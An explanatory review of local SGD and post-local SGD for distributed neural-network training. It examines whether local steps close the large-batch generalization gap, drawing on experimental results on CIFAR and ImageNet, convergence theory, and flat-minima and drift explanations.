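# Local SGD and Post-Local SGD as a Remedy for the Large-Batch Generalization Gap

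## What is the large-batch generalization gap, and how does post-local SGD work?

Local SGD is a method for training one neural network on many processors at once. Each processor trains its own copy of the network for a number of steps, then all the processors average their copies and continue from the average. In a variant called post-local SGD, the processors synchronize after every step for the first part of training and switch to local steps afterwards. *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* (Lin, Patel and colleagues, 2018; published at ICLR 2020) proposed this variant. It aimed to reduce both the time processors lose exchanging data and the drop in accuracy on new data that often comes with very large batches.

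### Why more workers mean larger batches

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss that measures how wrong its predictions are. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this in small steps. At each step, it draws a batch of training examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the move. One pass through the training set is an epoch. The gradient on a batch is only an estimate of the gradient over all the data, and smaller batches give noisier estimates.

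SGD steps must run in sequence, because each gradient depends on the weights from the previous step, but the work within a step can run in parallel. In data-parallel training, K workers, typically one graphics processor (GPU) each, hold identical copies of the model. Each worker computes a gradient on its own local batch of B_loc examples. The workers then average their gradients over the network that connects them, and all apply the same update. This procedure, usually called mini-batch SGD, performs one step of ordinary SGD on a global batch of K × B_loc examples.

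Engineers usually hold the local batch constant as they add workers, so the global batch grows with the number of workers, K. Keeping the global batch fixed would give each worker fewer examples, and GPUs process small batches inefficiently. Lin and colleagues timed a small image classifier, ResNet-20, on a Tesla V100 GPU and found that processing 4,096 images took about nine times as long in batches of 32 as in a single batch, and 2.7 times as long in batches of 128. With 128 examples per worker, sixteen workers make a global batch of 2,048. If the number of epochs stays the same, the number of updates falls by the same factor as the global batch grows.

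### A gap in test accuracy

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six networks until the loss stopped improving, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. The two batch sizes fitted the training data about equally well in most cases, but the large batch always did worse on new data, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. The largest difference was for a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. With large batches instead of small ones, its training accuracy rose from 99.1% to 99.6%, but its test accuracy fell from 63.1% to 57.8%. This drop in accuracy on new data, without a similar drop in training, is the generalization gap. Keskar and colleagues attributed it to "sharp" solutions, around which the loss rises steeply. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reproduces the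 association between large batches, sharpness and lower test accuracy.

A large batch can also prevent the network from fitting its training data, which is a different problem from the generalization gap. When Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a global batch of 2,048 reached 100% training accuracy, the same as a single worker with a batch of 128. With a global batch of 8,192, training accuracy got stuck at 81%, which is enough to explain poor test accuracy at that batch size.

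Test accuracy alone does not distinguish these two failures. *Tula* (2026), a study of the costs of distributed training, reports that the test accuracy of AlexNet, an older image classifier, fell from 82% to 37% as the batch size grew from 128 to 2,048. *Tula* calls this a generalization gap, but a drop this large looks more like failed optimization.

### Two early remedies

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the gap to the small number of updates in large-batch training. They trained a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 4,096, which gave validation accuracies of 92.8% and 86.1%. They then modified the large-batch run one change at a time. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which keeps the variance of each update roughly constant, brought accuracy to 89.3%. Batch normalization rescales a network's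 internal signals by their mean and variance over the batch, and computing those statistics over small sub-batches ("ghost" batches) brought accuracy to 90.5%. Finally, they gave the large-batch run as many updates as the small-batch run, and it reached 93.1%.

That last change closed the gap, but making the same number of updates with a batch 32 times larger takes 32 times as many epochs. Extra workers can share the additional computation, yet the run has just as many sequential steps as before, so the parallel hardware saves no time.

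In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) kept the number of epochs fixed and used a linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch grows by a factor of k. If the gradient hardly changes over k small-batch steps at rate η, one large-batch step over the same examples at rate kη produces nearly the same weights. This argument fails at the start of training, when the gradient changes quickly, so they added a warm-up that gradually raises the learning rate from η to kη over the first five epochs.

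Using both techniques, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with a batch size of 8,192 on 256 GPUs. Training took one hour, compared with 29 hours for a batch size of 256 on eight GPUs, and accuracy did not fall. They concluded that the main problem with large batches, at least on ImageNet, had been optimization rather than generalization. Accuracy dropped quickly at batch sizes beyond roughly 8,192. Hoffer and colleagues found that linear scaling worked less well on CIFAR-10 than their square-root rule.

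### Is the gap real?

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, doubted that large batches cause the generalization gap. They trained 168,160 models, tuning the learning rate and usually momentum (a running average of past gradients that SGD commonly uses) separately at each batch size. They write in the abstract, "We find no evidence that larger batch sizes degrade out-of-sample performance." In the body of the paper they are slightly more cautious, finding no evidence that a larger batch *necessarily* degrades quality and claiming to have "at least partially" reconciled the conflicting reports.

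Shallue and colleagues raise two objections to the earlier studies. First, tuning the learning rate for one batch size and setting the others by a formula favours the batch size that was tuned. They found no formula, linear or square-root, that held across their workloads. Second, the result depends on the training budget. In their experiments, small batches did better with a fixed number of epochs, which gives them many more updates, and large batches did better with a fixed number of updates, which gives them many more examples. They name the 2018 version of Lin and colleagues' paper among the studies open to both objections.

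Their evidence has limits too. They directly compared final quality only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, two small sets of greyscale images, and on a language model that they could not train long enough for its performance to level off. On ImageNet, batches above 16,384 missed the target error within the training budget until they added label smoothing, a regularization technique that softens the correct answers during training. Label smoothing reduced the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones, so large batches did have a disadvantage on ImageNet, though one that another technique could offset.

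Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ran the test that could answer both objections. They searched for the best learning rate at each batch size and gave every run the same number of updates, which if anything favours large batches. After 9,725 updates on CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet reached 94.9% test accuracy with a batch of 2,048 and 92.5% with a batch of 16,384, although the larger-batch run had processed eight times as many examples. This is the best evidence that a gap remains after fair tuning. However, the gap appears at larger batch sizes than earlier work had suggested, since the better result here came from a batch of 2,048, the global batch size in Lin and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 comparisons.

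For the published version of their paper, Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate of the large-batch baselines and also tried longer training. On CIFAR-100, training ResNet-20 with a batch of 4,096 for 500 epochs instead of 300 raised accuracy only from 67.3% to 67.4%, while a batch of 256 reached 68.8% in 300 epochs. This is a better response to the complaint about tuning than to the one about budgets, because 500 epochs at a batch of 4,096 come to about 6,100 updates, while the small-batch run made about 58,600. Matching that number of updates, as in Hoffer and colleagues' experiment, would have taken 4,800 epochs.

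More recent reports do not always settle the matter either. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 test accuracy of 85.5% at a batch size of 32 and 83.3% at 2,048, with perfect training accuracy at both. This is a generalization gap by definition, but the experiment fixed the number of epochs at 80 and set the learning rate with a scaling rule, the design that Shallue and colleagues criticized.

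The gap at very large batches is probably real but smaller than untuned comparisons suggest. Its cause matters less to someone training for a fixed number of epochs, because a method that recovers the lost accuracy without extra epochs would be useful whether the drop comes from the batch size itself or from having fewer updates.

### The update rules

Local SGD changes what workers do between exchanges. Write gₖ(w) for the average gradient over worker k's current batch, computed at weights w. Mini-batch SGD repeats one update, with an exchange each time:

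w ← w − η · (1/K) Σₖ gₖ(w)

In local SGD each worker has its own weights wₖ. It makes H updates alone, drawing a fresh batch of B_loc examples for each:

wₖ ← wₖ − η · gₖ(wₖ)  (H times)

Then the workers average their weights, and all restart from the result:

w ← (1/K) Σₖ wₖ

The two methods coincide when H = 1, because averaging the weights after one step from a common starting point is the same as averaging the gradients. *Trade-offs of Local SGD at Scale* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Frankle and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of averaging separately trained models to McDonald and colleagues (2009, 2010) and Zinkevich and colleagues (2010), who averaged once at the end of training. McMahan and colleagues (2017) applied periodic averaging to data that stay on users' devices and called it federated averaging.

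To make workers communicate H times less often, one can either keep mini-batch SGD and enlarge each worker's batch from B_loc to H × B_loc, or use local SGD with H steps on batches of B_loc. With K workers, both methods process K × H × B_loc examples between exchanges and exchange one number per weight, so their communication is identical. In that time, mini-batch SGD makes one update, while each local SGD worker makes H. With 16 workers, a local batch of 128 and H = 4, each round covers 8,192 examples. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, mini-batch SGD therefore makes about six updates per epoch, and each local SGD worker makes about 24.

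Goyal and colleagues' argument for linear scaling also shows how local SGD differs from large-batch SGD. If the large-batch run uses the scaled rate Hη, one of its steps adds up the same number of gradients, with the same weighting, as a round of local SGD. But it computes all of them at the starting weights, while local SGD computes each one at its worker's current weights. If the gradient barely changed over H steps, the two methods would give nearly the same result, so any advantage of local SGD over the larger batch must come from changes in the gradient during those steps.

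### The post-local schedule

Post-local SGD changes H once during training. Up to a switching step t′, H = 1 and training is plain mini-batch SGD. After t′, H is fixed at a larger value, such as 16. Lin and colleagues place t′ at the first learning-rate decay, when a standard schedule cuts η by a factor of ten. They train ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs and cut the rate at epochs 150 and 225, so the switch comes at epoch 150.

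Training is unchanged before the switch, so existing warm-up and learning-rate schedules need no new tuning. After the switch, each worker updates on only its own 128 examples but keeps the learning rate set for the global batch of 2,048, apart from the scheduled cuts. Lin and colleagues reported that this restored the accuracy of small-batch training in their experiments and attributed the effect to added gradient noise and flatter solutions.

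Post-local SGD synchronizes less often than mini-batch SGD. With 16 workers and a local batch of 128, an epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 50,000 / 2,048 ≈ 24.4 updates, so 300 epochs take about 7,320. Mini-batch SGD synchronizes at every update. Post-local SGD with H = 16 synchronizes at each of the 3,660 updates before epoch 150 and then once every 16 updates, which adds about 230 synchronizations for a total of about 3,890.

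| Method (16 workers, 300 epochs) | Updates per worker | Synchronizations |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch SGD, local batch 128 | 7,320 | 7,320 |
| Mini-batch SGD, local batch 2,048 | 460 | 460 |
| Local SGD from the start, H = 16 | 7,320 | 460 |
| Post-local SGD, H = 16 | 7,320 | 3,890 |
| Post-local SGD, H = 32 | 7,320 | 3,780 |

Doubling H from 16 to 32 saves only about 110 more synchronizations, because nearly all the remaining ones come before the switch. If a share p of the updates comes before the switch, post-local SGD needs p + (1 − p)/H times as many synchronizations as mini-batch SGD. It can therefore reduce synchronizations by at most a factor of 1/p, however large H is. That limit is two here and three on the usual 90-epoch ImageNet schedule, where the switch comes at the first decay, after epoch 30.

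An earlier switch would raise the limit, but Lin and colleagues ran into optimization problems when they used local SGD from the start with 16 workers and H = 16. Holding H at 1 for up to 50 epochs did not solve these problems. The training curve had settled by then, but the local steps soon disturbed it again.

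## What did the 2020 paper measure?

### Training time

Lin and colleagues ran most of their experiments on eight servers, each with two Nvidia Titan Xp GPUs, connected by a 10-gigabit-per-second network. Their main test case was ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with a local batch of 128 per GPU. Every method trained for 300 epochs, so none could gain accuracy by processing more examples.

The first experiments used local SGD from the start of training and measured how long it took to reach 91.2% test accuracy, the figure that ResNet's inventors had published for this network. On 16 GPUs, local SGD with H = 8 reached it 2.59 times as fast as mini-batch SGD. The target is fairly low, since mini-batch SGD on 16 GPUs finished at 92.48% and local SGD with H = 8 at 92.0%. With H = 2, local SGD finished at 92.57%, matching the baseline, and the speed-up was 1.76.

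These speed-ups depend heavily on the cluster. A full 300-epoch run took 20.1 minutes with H = 1, 14.0 with H = 2, 9.2 with H = 8 and 8.3 with H = 32, and larger values of H were slightly slower. Going from H = 1 to H = 2 removed about 3,660 synchronizations and saved 6.1 minutes, or about a tenth of a second per synchronization. But ResNet-20 has only 270,000 weights, about one megabyte, which a 10-gigabit link can carry in roughly a millisecond. Most of the time saved therefore probably came from avoiding delays that don't depend on the amount of data sent, such as network latency, software overhead and waiting for the slowest worker. A cluster where these delays are shorter would gain less from local steps on a model this small.

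Post-local SGD saves less time than local SGD, since it synchronizes at every step for the first half of the run. Lin and colleagues report its speed as a multiple of the speed of one GPU, over the whole run:

| Network (CIFAR-10, 16 GPUs) | Weights | Mini-batch SGD | Post-local SGD, H = 16 | Post-local SGD, H = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 9.45 | 12.24 | 13.00 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 1.06 million | 8.31 | 10.80 | 11.37 |
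| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.33 | 7.94 | 8.19 |

With H = 16, post-local SGD was about 1.3 times as fast as mini-batch SGD for ResNet-20 and 1.5 times as fast for WideResNet, which has far more weights to exchange. These ratios between methods are more trustworthy than the speedups over a single GPU. In the second half of training alone, the speedup for ResNet-20 was 17.33 with H = 16 and 20.80 with H = 32. Dividing the work among sixteen GPUs can explain a speedup of at most 16, so the single-GPU run probably carried some overhead that the parallel runs avoided.

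On ImageNet, the local phase of post-local SGD ran 1.35 times as fast as mini-batch SGD. The first 30 of the 90 epochs were the same in both methods, so the whole run would have been about 1.2 times as fast.

Post-local SGD can also be combined with methods that shrink each message. One such method, EF-signSGD, sends little more than the sign of each number and carries the resulting error over to the next message. Adding post-local SGD with H = 64 to EF-signSGD raised ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.19% to 69.49%.

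### Convergence guarantees

Communicating less often helps only if the optimization does not then need many more steps. Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that local SGD can meet this condition, at least for strongly convex losses. A strongly convex loss curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed quadratic bowl, so it has a single minimum. If K workers each make T updates with batches of b examples, the error of mini-batch SGD eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/(KTb). Local SGD achieves the same rate as long as H, the number of local updates between synchronizations, is at most of the order of √(T/(Kb)). With K and b fixed, it can therefore reduce the number of synchronizations by a factor proportional to √T.

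The proof uses the average of the workers' weights at every step, even when no worker computes it. This average moves almost as it would under mini-batch SGD, with an extra error that depends on how far apart the workers have drifted. After H steps at learning rate η, the squared distance between them is at most of order η²H². Since η shrinks roughly as 1/T in the analysis, the extra error is of order H²/T². It stays below the main error, 1/(KTb), as long as H² is below T/(Kb).

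In the CIFAR-10 experiments, T is about 7,320, K is 16 and b is 128, so √(T/(Kb)) is about 1.9. The theorem therefore gives little support for H = 16 in a run this short. It does not rule that value out, because it omits constant factors and does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. For non-convex losses, Stich cites a stricter condition from Yu and colleagues, under which H may grow only as T^(1/4)/K^(3/4), or about 1.2 here, again without constants.

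Stich also tested local SGD on logistic regression, a simple convex problem. He concluded that large values of H suit long runs or small clusters but need more care in short runs on many workers. He suggested increasing H over time when the length of the run is unknown. Post-local SGD increases H in a single jump.

Stich compared local SGD with mini-batch SGD that synchronizes at every step. In *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?*, Woodworth, Patel, Stich, Bullins and colleagues (2020) used a more demanding baseline, mini-batch SGD that synchronizes as rarely as local SGD and computes a larger batch between synchronizations. They showed that, at typical noise levels, every earlier guarantee they knew of for local SGD on general convex losses, including Stich's, was worse than the known guarantee for this baseline.

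They then proved better bounds. With R synchronization rounds, and all constants describing the problem set to one, the worst-case errors are of the following order:

- Mini-batch SGD: 1/R + 1/√(KHR)
- Local SGD, upper bound: 1/(H^(1/3) · R^(2/3)) + 1/√(KHR)
- Local SGD, lower bound: 1/(HR)^(2/3) + 1/√(KHR)

The last term is the same in all three and reflects the limited number of examples, which no method of this kind can avoid. When the other term dominates, local SGD has the better worst case if H is larger than R, and mini-batch SGD does if H is smaller than √R. The bounds do not determine which has the better worst case when H is between √R and R.

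Extra local steps can hurt, but not on a quadratic loss. The gradient of a quadratic loss is a linear function of the weights, so the average of the workers' gradients equals the gradient at their average weights, and the averaged model progresses as if the workers had synchronized at every step. Woodworth and colleagues proved that local SGD's guarantee on quadratic losses is always at least as good as mini-batch SGD's.

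On other convex losses, averaging can introduce a bias. For example, suppose a one-dimensional loss rises more steeply to the right of its minimum than to the left, and every worker starts at the minimum. Noise pushes some workers right and others left. The steeper slope pulls the workers on the right back harder, so after a few steps the average lies to the left of the minimum. Adding workers does not remove this bias, because they all share it, whereas mini-batch SGD with enough workers would average the noise away and stay at the minimum. In a logistic regression experiment, Woodworth and colleagues found that local SGD did worse than mini-batch SGD at H = 5, improved relative to it at H = 40, and was far ahead at H = 200.

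Neural networks do not seem to follow this pattern. Lin and colleagues compared the two methods with 16 workers and H = 4, which gives about 1,830 rounds. H is then far below √R ≈ 43, so mini-batch SGD should have the better worst-case bound for convex losses. Yet local SGD reached 95% *training* accuracy, while mini-batch SGD with the same communication plateaued at 81%.

Theoretical results have remained mixed since. *Local SGD and Federated Averaging Through the Lens of Time Complexity* (2025) proves that local SGD is worse than mini-batch SGD when both computation and communication time are counted. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) proves an error bound that extra rounds reduce more than extra local steps do. According to *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (2026), local SGD can have an advantage when workers have ample time to compute between rounds and their gradients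 have little noise, but it is still unknown which conditions guarantee an advantage when workers hold different data. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) proves that an accelerated form of mini-batch SGD is optimal for one class of problems where workers hold different data. Differing data is not a complication in Lin and colleagues' experiments, because they reshuffled the data across all workers every epoch.

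All these results concern how quickly training lowers the loss. They do not guarantee that local steps improve accuracy on new data, so that claim depends on experiments.

### A control with equal communication

The most informative of these experiments compares two ways to communicate less in the second half of training. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and a global batch of 2,048 until the first learning-rate decay. After that, one version increased the mini-batch SGD batch to 16,384, and the other switched to local SGD with H = 8. Both processed 16,384 examples between synchronizations. Test accuracy was 92.0% with the larger batch, 92.9% with post-local SGD, and 92.5% with a batch of 2,048 throughout.

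Rare synchronization does not explain the benefit, because the larger batch synchronized just as rarely and did worse. The 0.9-point difference, averaged over three runs, is large compared with the spread of about 0.2 points in similar experiments. With four workers and H = 16, however, the same comparison gave 92.5% and 92.7%, which are too close to support much of a conclusion.

After the switch, each post-local worker makes about 3,660 updates, while the large-batch run makes about 460. The control alone therefore cannot separate the effect of local noise from the effect of making more updates. The paper also does not specify whether the learning rate increased when the batch size did.

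### Accuracy on CIFAR

Comparing post-local SGD with an unchanged large batch avoids that problem, because the number of updates per worker is then the same. The clearest results come from CIFAR-100 with 32 workers and a global batch of 4,096. The small-batch baseline used a batch of 256, and each figure is the mean test accuracy of three runs, with their spread:

| Method | ResNet-20 | DenseNet-40-12 | WideResNet-28-10 |
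|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 68.84 ± 0.06 | 74.85 ± 0.14 | 79.78 ± 0.16 |
| Large batch | 67.34 ± 0.34 | 73.00 ± 0.04 | 77.82 ± 0.65 |
| Post-local SGD, H = 8 | 68.38 ± 0.48 | 74.50 ± 0.34 | 79.53 ± 0.45 |
| Post-local SGD, H = 16 | 68.30 ± 0.30 | 74.96 ± 0.30 | 79.80 ± 0.39 |

The large batch lowered test accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points, and post-local SGD recovered most or all of that loss without extra epochs or updates. Lin and colleagues write that it can "perfectly close" the gap. That is fair for DenseNet and WideResNet with H = 16, but ResNet-20 recovered only about 1.0 of its 1.5 points.

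After longer training (400 epochs) on ResNet-20, post-local SGD with H = 8 nearly matched the small batch, reaching 69.06% against 69.07%. The large batch gained almost nothing from the extra epochs and was still at 67.55%.

The evidence from CIFAR-10 is much weaker. With 16 workers and a global batch of 2,048, ResNet-20 scored 92.48 ± 0.17, against 92.63 ± 0.26 for the small batch. That 0.15-point gap is within the variation between runs, and the gap for DenseNet was only 0.05 points, so post-local SGD had little lost accuracy to recover. With H = 32, it raised ResNet-20 to 93.02 ± 0.24. If that gain is real, it improves on small-batch training rather than just recovering accuracy lost to large batches.

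At this batch size, post-local SGD beat large-batch training in all twelve comparisons, which covered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three networks and two values of H. The margins ranged from 0.07 to 1.34 points. Pairs of comparisons share a baseline, so the twelve are not independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all the results.

Poor tuning of the baselines is a more serious worry. On CIFAR, Lin and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at each batch size and left post-local SGD on default settings, which should favour the baselines. For a batch of 2,048, they tried 15, 15.5, 16, 16.5 and 17 times the rate for a batch of 128, and extended the range whenever the best result was at either end. They argue that this search would also find the rates given by other scaling rules, but the square-root rule gives a factor of four. With steps this fine, random variation between runs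 could easily produce a false peak near 16 and end the search there.

They also kept momentum at 0.9 and fixed the weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) and the learning-rate warm-up and decay schedule. Shallue and colleagues usually tuned momentum too. A wider search might raise the large-batch scores somewhat, and even a small increase could erase the CIFAR-10 differences. It is less likely to erase the gaps of 1.5 to 2 points on CIFAR-100.

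### ImageNet and language modelling

For ImageNet, Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs and applied Goyal and colleagues' learning-rate recipe to both methods without further tuning. They also tested LARS, an optimizer designed for large batches that sets a separate learning rate for each layer.

| Global batch and optimizer | Mini-batch accuracy (%) | Post-local accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
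| 4,096, SGD | 75.87 | 76.18 |
| 8,192, SGD | 75.64 | 75.65 |
| 8,192, LARS | 75.99 | 76.13 |
| 16,384, LARS | 74.52 | 75.23 |

At a batch size of 8,192 with ordinary SGD, the gain of 0.01 percentage points amounts to five of the 50,000 test images. The method may have had no lost accuracy to recover, since Goyal and colleagues had found no loss up to that batch size. A batch size of 16,384 is a better test, because mini-batch training with LARS scored 1.47 points lower there than at 8,192. Post-local SGD made up about half of that difference. However, the ImageNet results include no measure of spread, so it is unclear how much of even this gain would appear if the experiment were repeated.

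The only test of post-local SGD outside image classification used an LSTM, an older type of language model, trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Average perplexity was 86.50 with a small batch and 86.90 with a batch of 1,024, while post-local SGD averaged 86.61 with H = 8 and 86.85 with H = 16. The large-batch runs had a spread of 0.49, which is larger than the difference between any two of these averages. Lin and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and expect larger benefits at larger batch sizes, which they did not test on text.

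## When do local steps improve test accuracy, and why?

### Lower accuracy on ImageNet

Lin and colleagues' strongest evidence came from small images. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues ran a much larger study on ImageNet and found that local steps made training faster but usually lowered accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 for 90 epochs, with 32 images per worker, 8 to 64 workers and H up to 8. Accuracy fell whenever they raised H or added workers. It fell less with post-local SGD, which switched to local steps at epoch 30, than with local SGD from the start.

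The losses correlated with the product H × K, so 16 workers with H = 8 did about as well as 64 workers with H = 2. With a fixed local batch, this product determines how many times the workers average their models per epoch.

These experiments provide little evidence about the large-batch gap. The global batch ranged only from 256 to 2,048, whereas Lin and colleagues' ImageNet batches started at 4,096. Mini-batch SGD lost no accuracy over the smaller range, so local steps had no gap to close. Training accuracy fell along with validation accuracy, which suggests that the local steps slowed optimization.

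Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues then varied the switching point from epoch 15 to epoch 85, with 64 workers. Switching later generally gave better accuracy but saved less communication, and switching just after a learning-rate cut helped. On TinyImageNet, a smaller, low-resolution version of ImageNet, post-local SGD did beat mini-batch SGD when the switch followed the first cut. They concluded that the effect depends on the scale of the task.

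In their training curves, switching to local steps immediately raised training error above that of mini-batch SGD and lowered validation error below that of mini-batch SGD. When the switch came early, the validation advantage was gone by the end of training, so they recommended switching late.

### Gradient noise and flat minima

Lin and colleagues attributed their gains to gradient noise, which they suggested leads training to flatter minima. The variance of this noise is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. In local SGD with K workers, each worker uses a batch K times smaller than the global batch, so the noise in its updates has about K times the variance.

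This explanation is incomplete because averaging the K workers' independent errors divides the variance by K again. As in the comparison with a larger batch, a lasting difference must come from how the gradient changes as the workers' parameters move apart.

Lin and colleagues also measured the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Post-local SGD reached solutions with smaller eigenvalues, and therefore less curvature, than mini-batch SGD did with the same global batch of 2,048. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Dinh and colleagues (2017) dispute the link between flatness and generalization.

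The objection is that sharpness can change while the network's predictions stay the same. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output, and therefore test accuracy, unchanged. But it raises the curvature with respect to the second layer's weights a hundredfold. Sharpness therefore cannot determine generalization on its own, though it may still be informative when two runs share a starting point and architecture, as they do here.

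Recent measurements support this limited use. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) reports that on ResNet-20, raising the batch size from 32 to 8,192 increased the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 94 to 613 and the gap between test and training loss from 0.229 to 0.399. Across 20 runs at a single batch size, however, sharpness and this gap showed no correlation. In a comparison of optimizers, SGD without momentum found the sharpest solutions but had the smallest gap.

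The link between sharpness and generalization may also be weaker when several workers train separate copies. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning* (Dimlioglu and Choromanska, 2025) ranked CIFAR-10 models by sharpness and by generalization gap. For models trained on one worker, the rank correlation between the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the gap was about 0.8. With four workers that periodically pulled their copies towards a shared average, it was 0.44 with data augmentation and 0.17 without.

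### How local steps produce a drift towards flatter minima

In *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyzed what happens when the workers move apart. They first proved that local SGD and mini-batch SGD with the same learning rate η, local batch size and number of workers stay close for about 1/η steps. Training can approach a minimum in that time, so any difference in where the two methods end up must build up later.

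Large networks typically have many connected minima, which Gu and colleagues model as a smooth surface of solutions with equally low loss. Once training reaches this surface, the average gradient is nearly zero, but noise keeps moving the weights and can carry them far along the surface over about 1/η² steps.

An example with two weights, x and y, shows why the movement has a preferred direction. Suppose the loss is ½·a(y)·x². Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, so the minima form the floor of a valley running in the y direction, and a(y) measures how steeply the sides rise. The slope along the valley is ½·a′(y)·x², which is zero on the floor. Away from the floor, gradient descent moves y towards places where the valley is wider. Noise keeps pushing x away from zero in both directions, but x² is positive either way, so the small movements in y add up.

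With mini-batch SGD, the typical size of x² is proportional to η/B, where B is the global batch. Each step moves y by η times the slope, an amount proportional to η², so the drift takes about 1/η² steps to matter. With local SGD, each worker has noisier gradients, so its x² can grow up to K times larger. All the workers drift the same way along the valley, and averaging cancels their scatter across the valley but preserves this shared drift. The drift moves the average from one minimum to another. The same kind of bias can hurt local SGD on convex losses by pushing the average away from the only minimum.

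The workers need time to spread out after each average. For a direction with curvature λ, Gu and colleagues' formula makes the drift of local SGD stronger than that of mini-batch SGD by the factor

1 + (K − 1)·ψ(2ηHλ), where ψ(x) = 1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x.

The function ψ rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. With 16 workers, local steps multiply the drift by about 1.7 when 2ηHλ = 0.1, 6.5 when it is 1, and 14.5 when it is 10. Local steps add almost nothing to the drift when ηH is very small, and the drift approaches K times its usual strength when ηH is large.

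Gu and colleagues' full description is a slow stochastic differential equation, which models gradual motion as a steady drift plus random movement. Local steps strengthen the drift and leave the random movement along the surface unchanged. They proved that the equation tracks local SGD over about 1/η² steps when H is proportional to 1/η, with an error that shrinks as η does. The proof assumes a smooth loss and excludes weight decay and normalization layers, which most image classifiers use, but Gu and colleagues expect similar behaviour in those cases.

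Gu and colleagues hypothesize that a stronger drift improves test accuracy for common networks on standard benchmarks. Their theorem does not include this claim, and they derive no difference in test accuracy between the two methods.

They offer some indirect evidence. In one experiment, mini-batch SGD stayed about two points behind local SGD even with a higher learning rate, which strengthens both the drift and the random movement. They also argue that a looser fit to the training data doesn't explain why local SGD generalizes better. Mini-batch SGD stopped early can have an even higher training loss than post-local SGD, yet it generalizes worse.

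Later work supports one part of the mechanism. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, found that workers' copies of the model differ substantially along the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, as the valley example requires. Their experiments used four workers, H = 5 and training sets of 5,000 examples, and did not test whether these differences improve accuracy. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) derives a different effect for quadratic losses: local steps give less weight to directions where one worker's loss curves sharply. That effect depends on workers having different losses, so it cannot explain Lin and colleagues' results, where all workers drew on the same data.

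### Small learning rates and long training

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Gu and colleagues found that local SGD reaches higher test accuracy than mini-batch SGD if the learning rate is small, training continues for long enough, and H suits the learning rate. Starting with mini-batch SGD was unnecessary, though it made the benefit appear sooner. Local SGD often did worse during the first few epochs.

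In the main comparison, Local SGD and mini-batch SGD both continued from a mini-batch SGD checkpoint and used the learning rate that worked best for mini-batch SGD. Local SGD improved test accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 with H = 750, and by 0.3 points on ImageNet with H = 26.

Some of the 1.1-point gain on CIFAR-10 may come from averaging the workers' weights rather than from drift. With a global batch of 4,096, the 250 epochs after the checkpoint contain about 3,050 updates, so with H = 750 the workers averaged their weights only about four times. Averaging a few separately trained networks can itself improve accuracy. For example, Gupta and colleagues (2020) let workers train alone after a synchronized phase, averaged their weights once at the end, and also beat synchronized SGD.

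These conditions help to reconcile the earlier studies. Switching early leaves plenty of time for the drift to act, but the learning rate is still high, so the workers' copies can diverge too far. Switching late avoids that problem but leaves fewer steps for the drift. The best switching point therefore depends on the dataset and schedule, and it may not always be the first learning-rate cut, which Lin and colleagues chose. Gu and colleagues point out that in Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues' own ImageNet plots, post-local SGD outperforms mini-batch SGD when the switch comes at the second cut.

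The theory also suggests why the benefit faded in those experiments. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues kept H fixed, so every tenfold cut in the learning rate also cut ηH tenfold and removed most of the extra drift. Gu and colleagues reproduced the fading and found that raising H after the cut preserved the gain, which makes the choice of H a more convincing explanation than the scale of the task.

Under the theory, local SGD is not a complete remedy for the large-batch generalization gap. Part of the gap can open early in training, while the learning rate is high, and Gu and colleagues say local SGD cannot prevent this at that stage. The later drift may make up for the lost accuracy but does not remove the original cause.

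*On the Choice of Learning Rate for Local SGD* (Balles, S and Archambeau, 2024) is less favourable to local SGD. With the best learning rate for each method, local SGD matched synchronized SGD but needed more iterations, so it saved time only when communication was much slower than computation. A small learning rate and long training have drawbacks, even when they make local steps look better.

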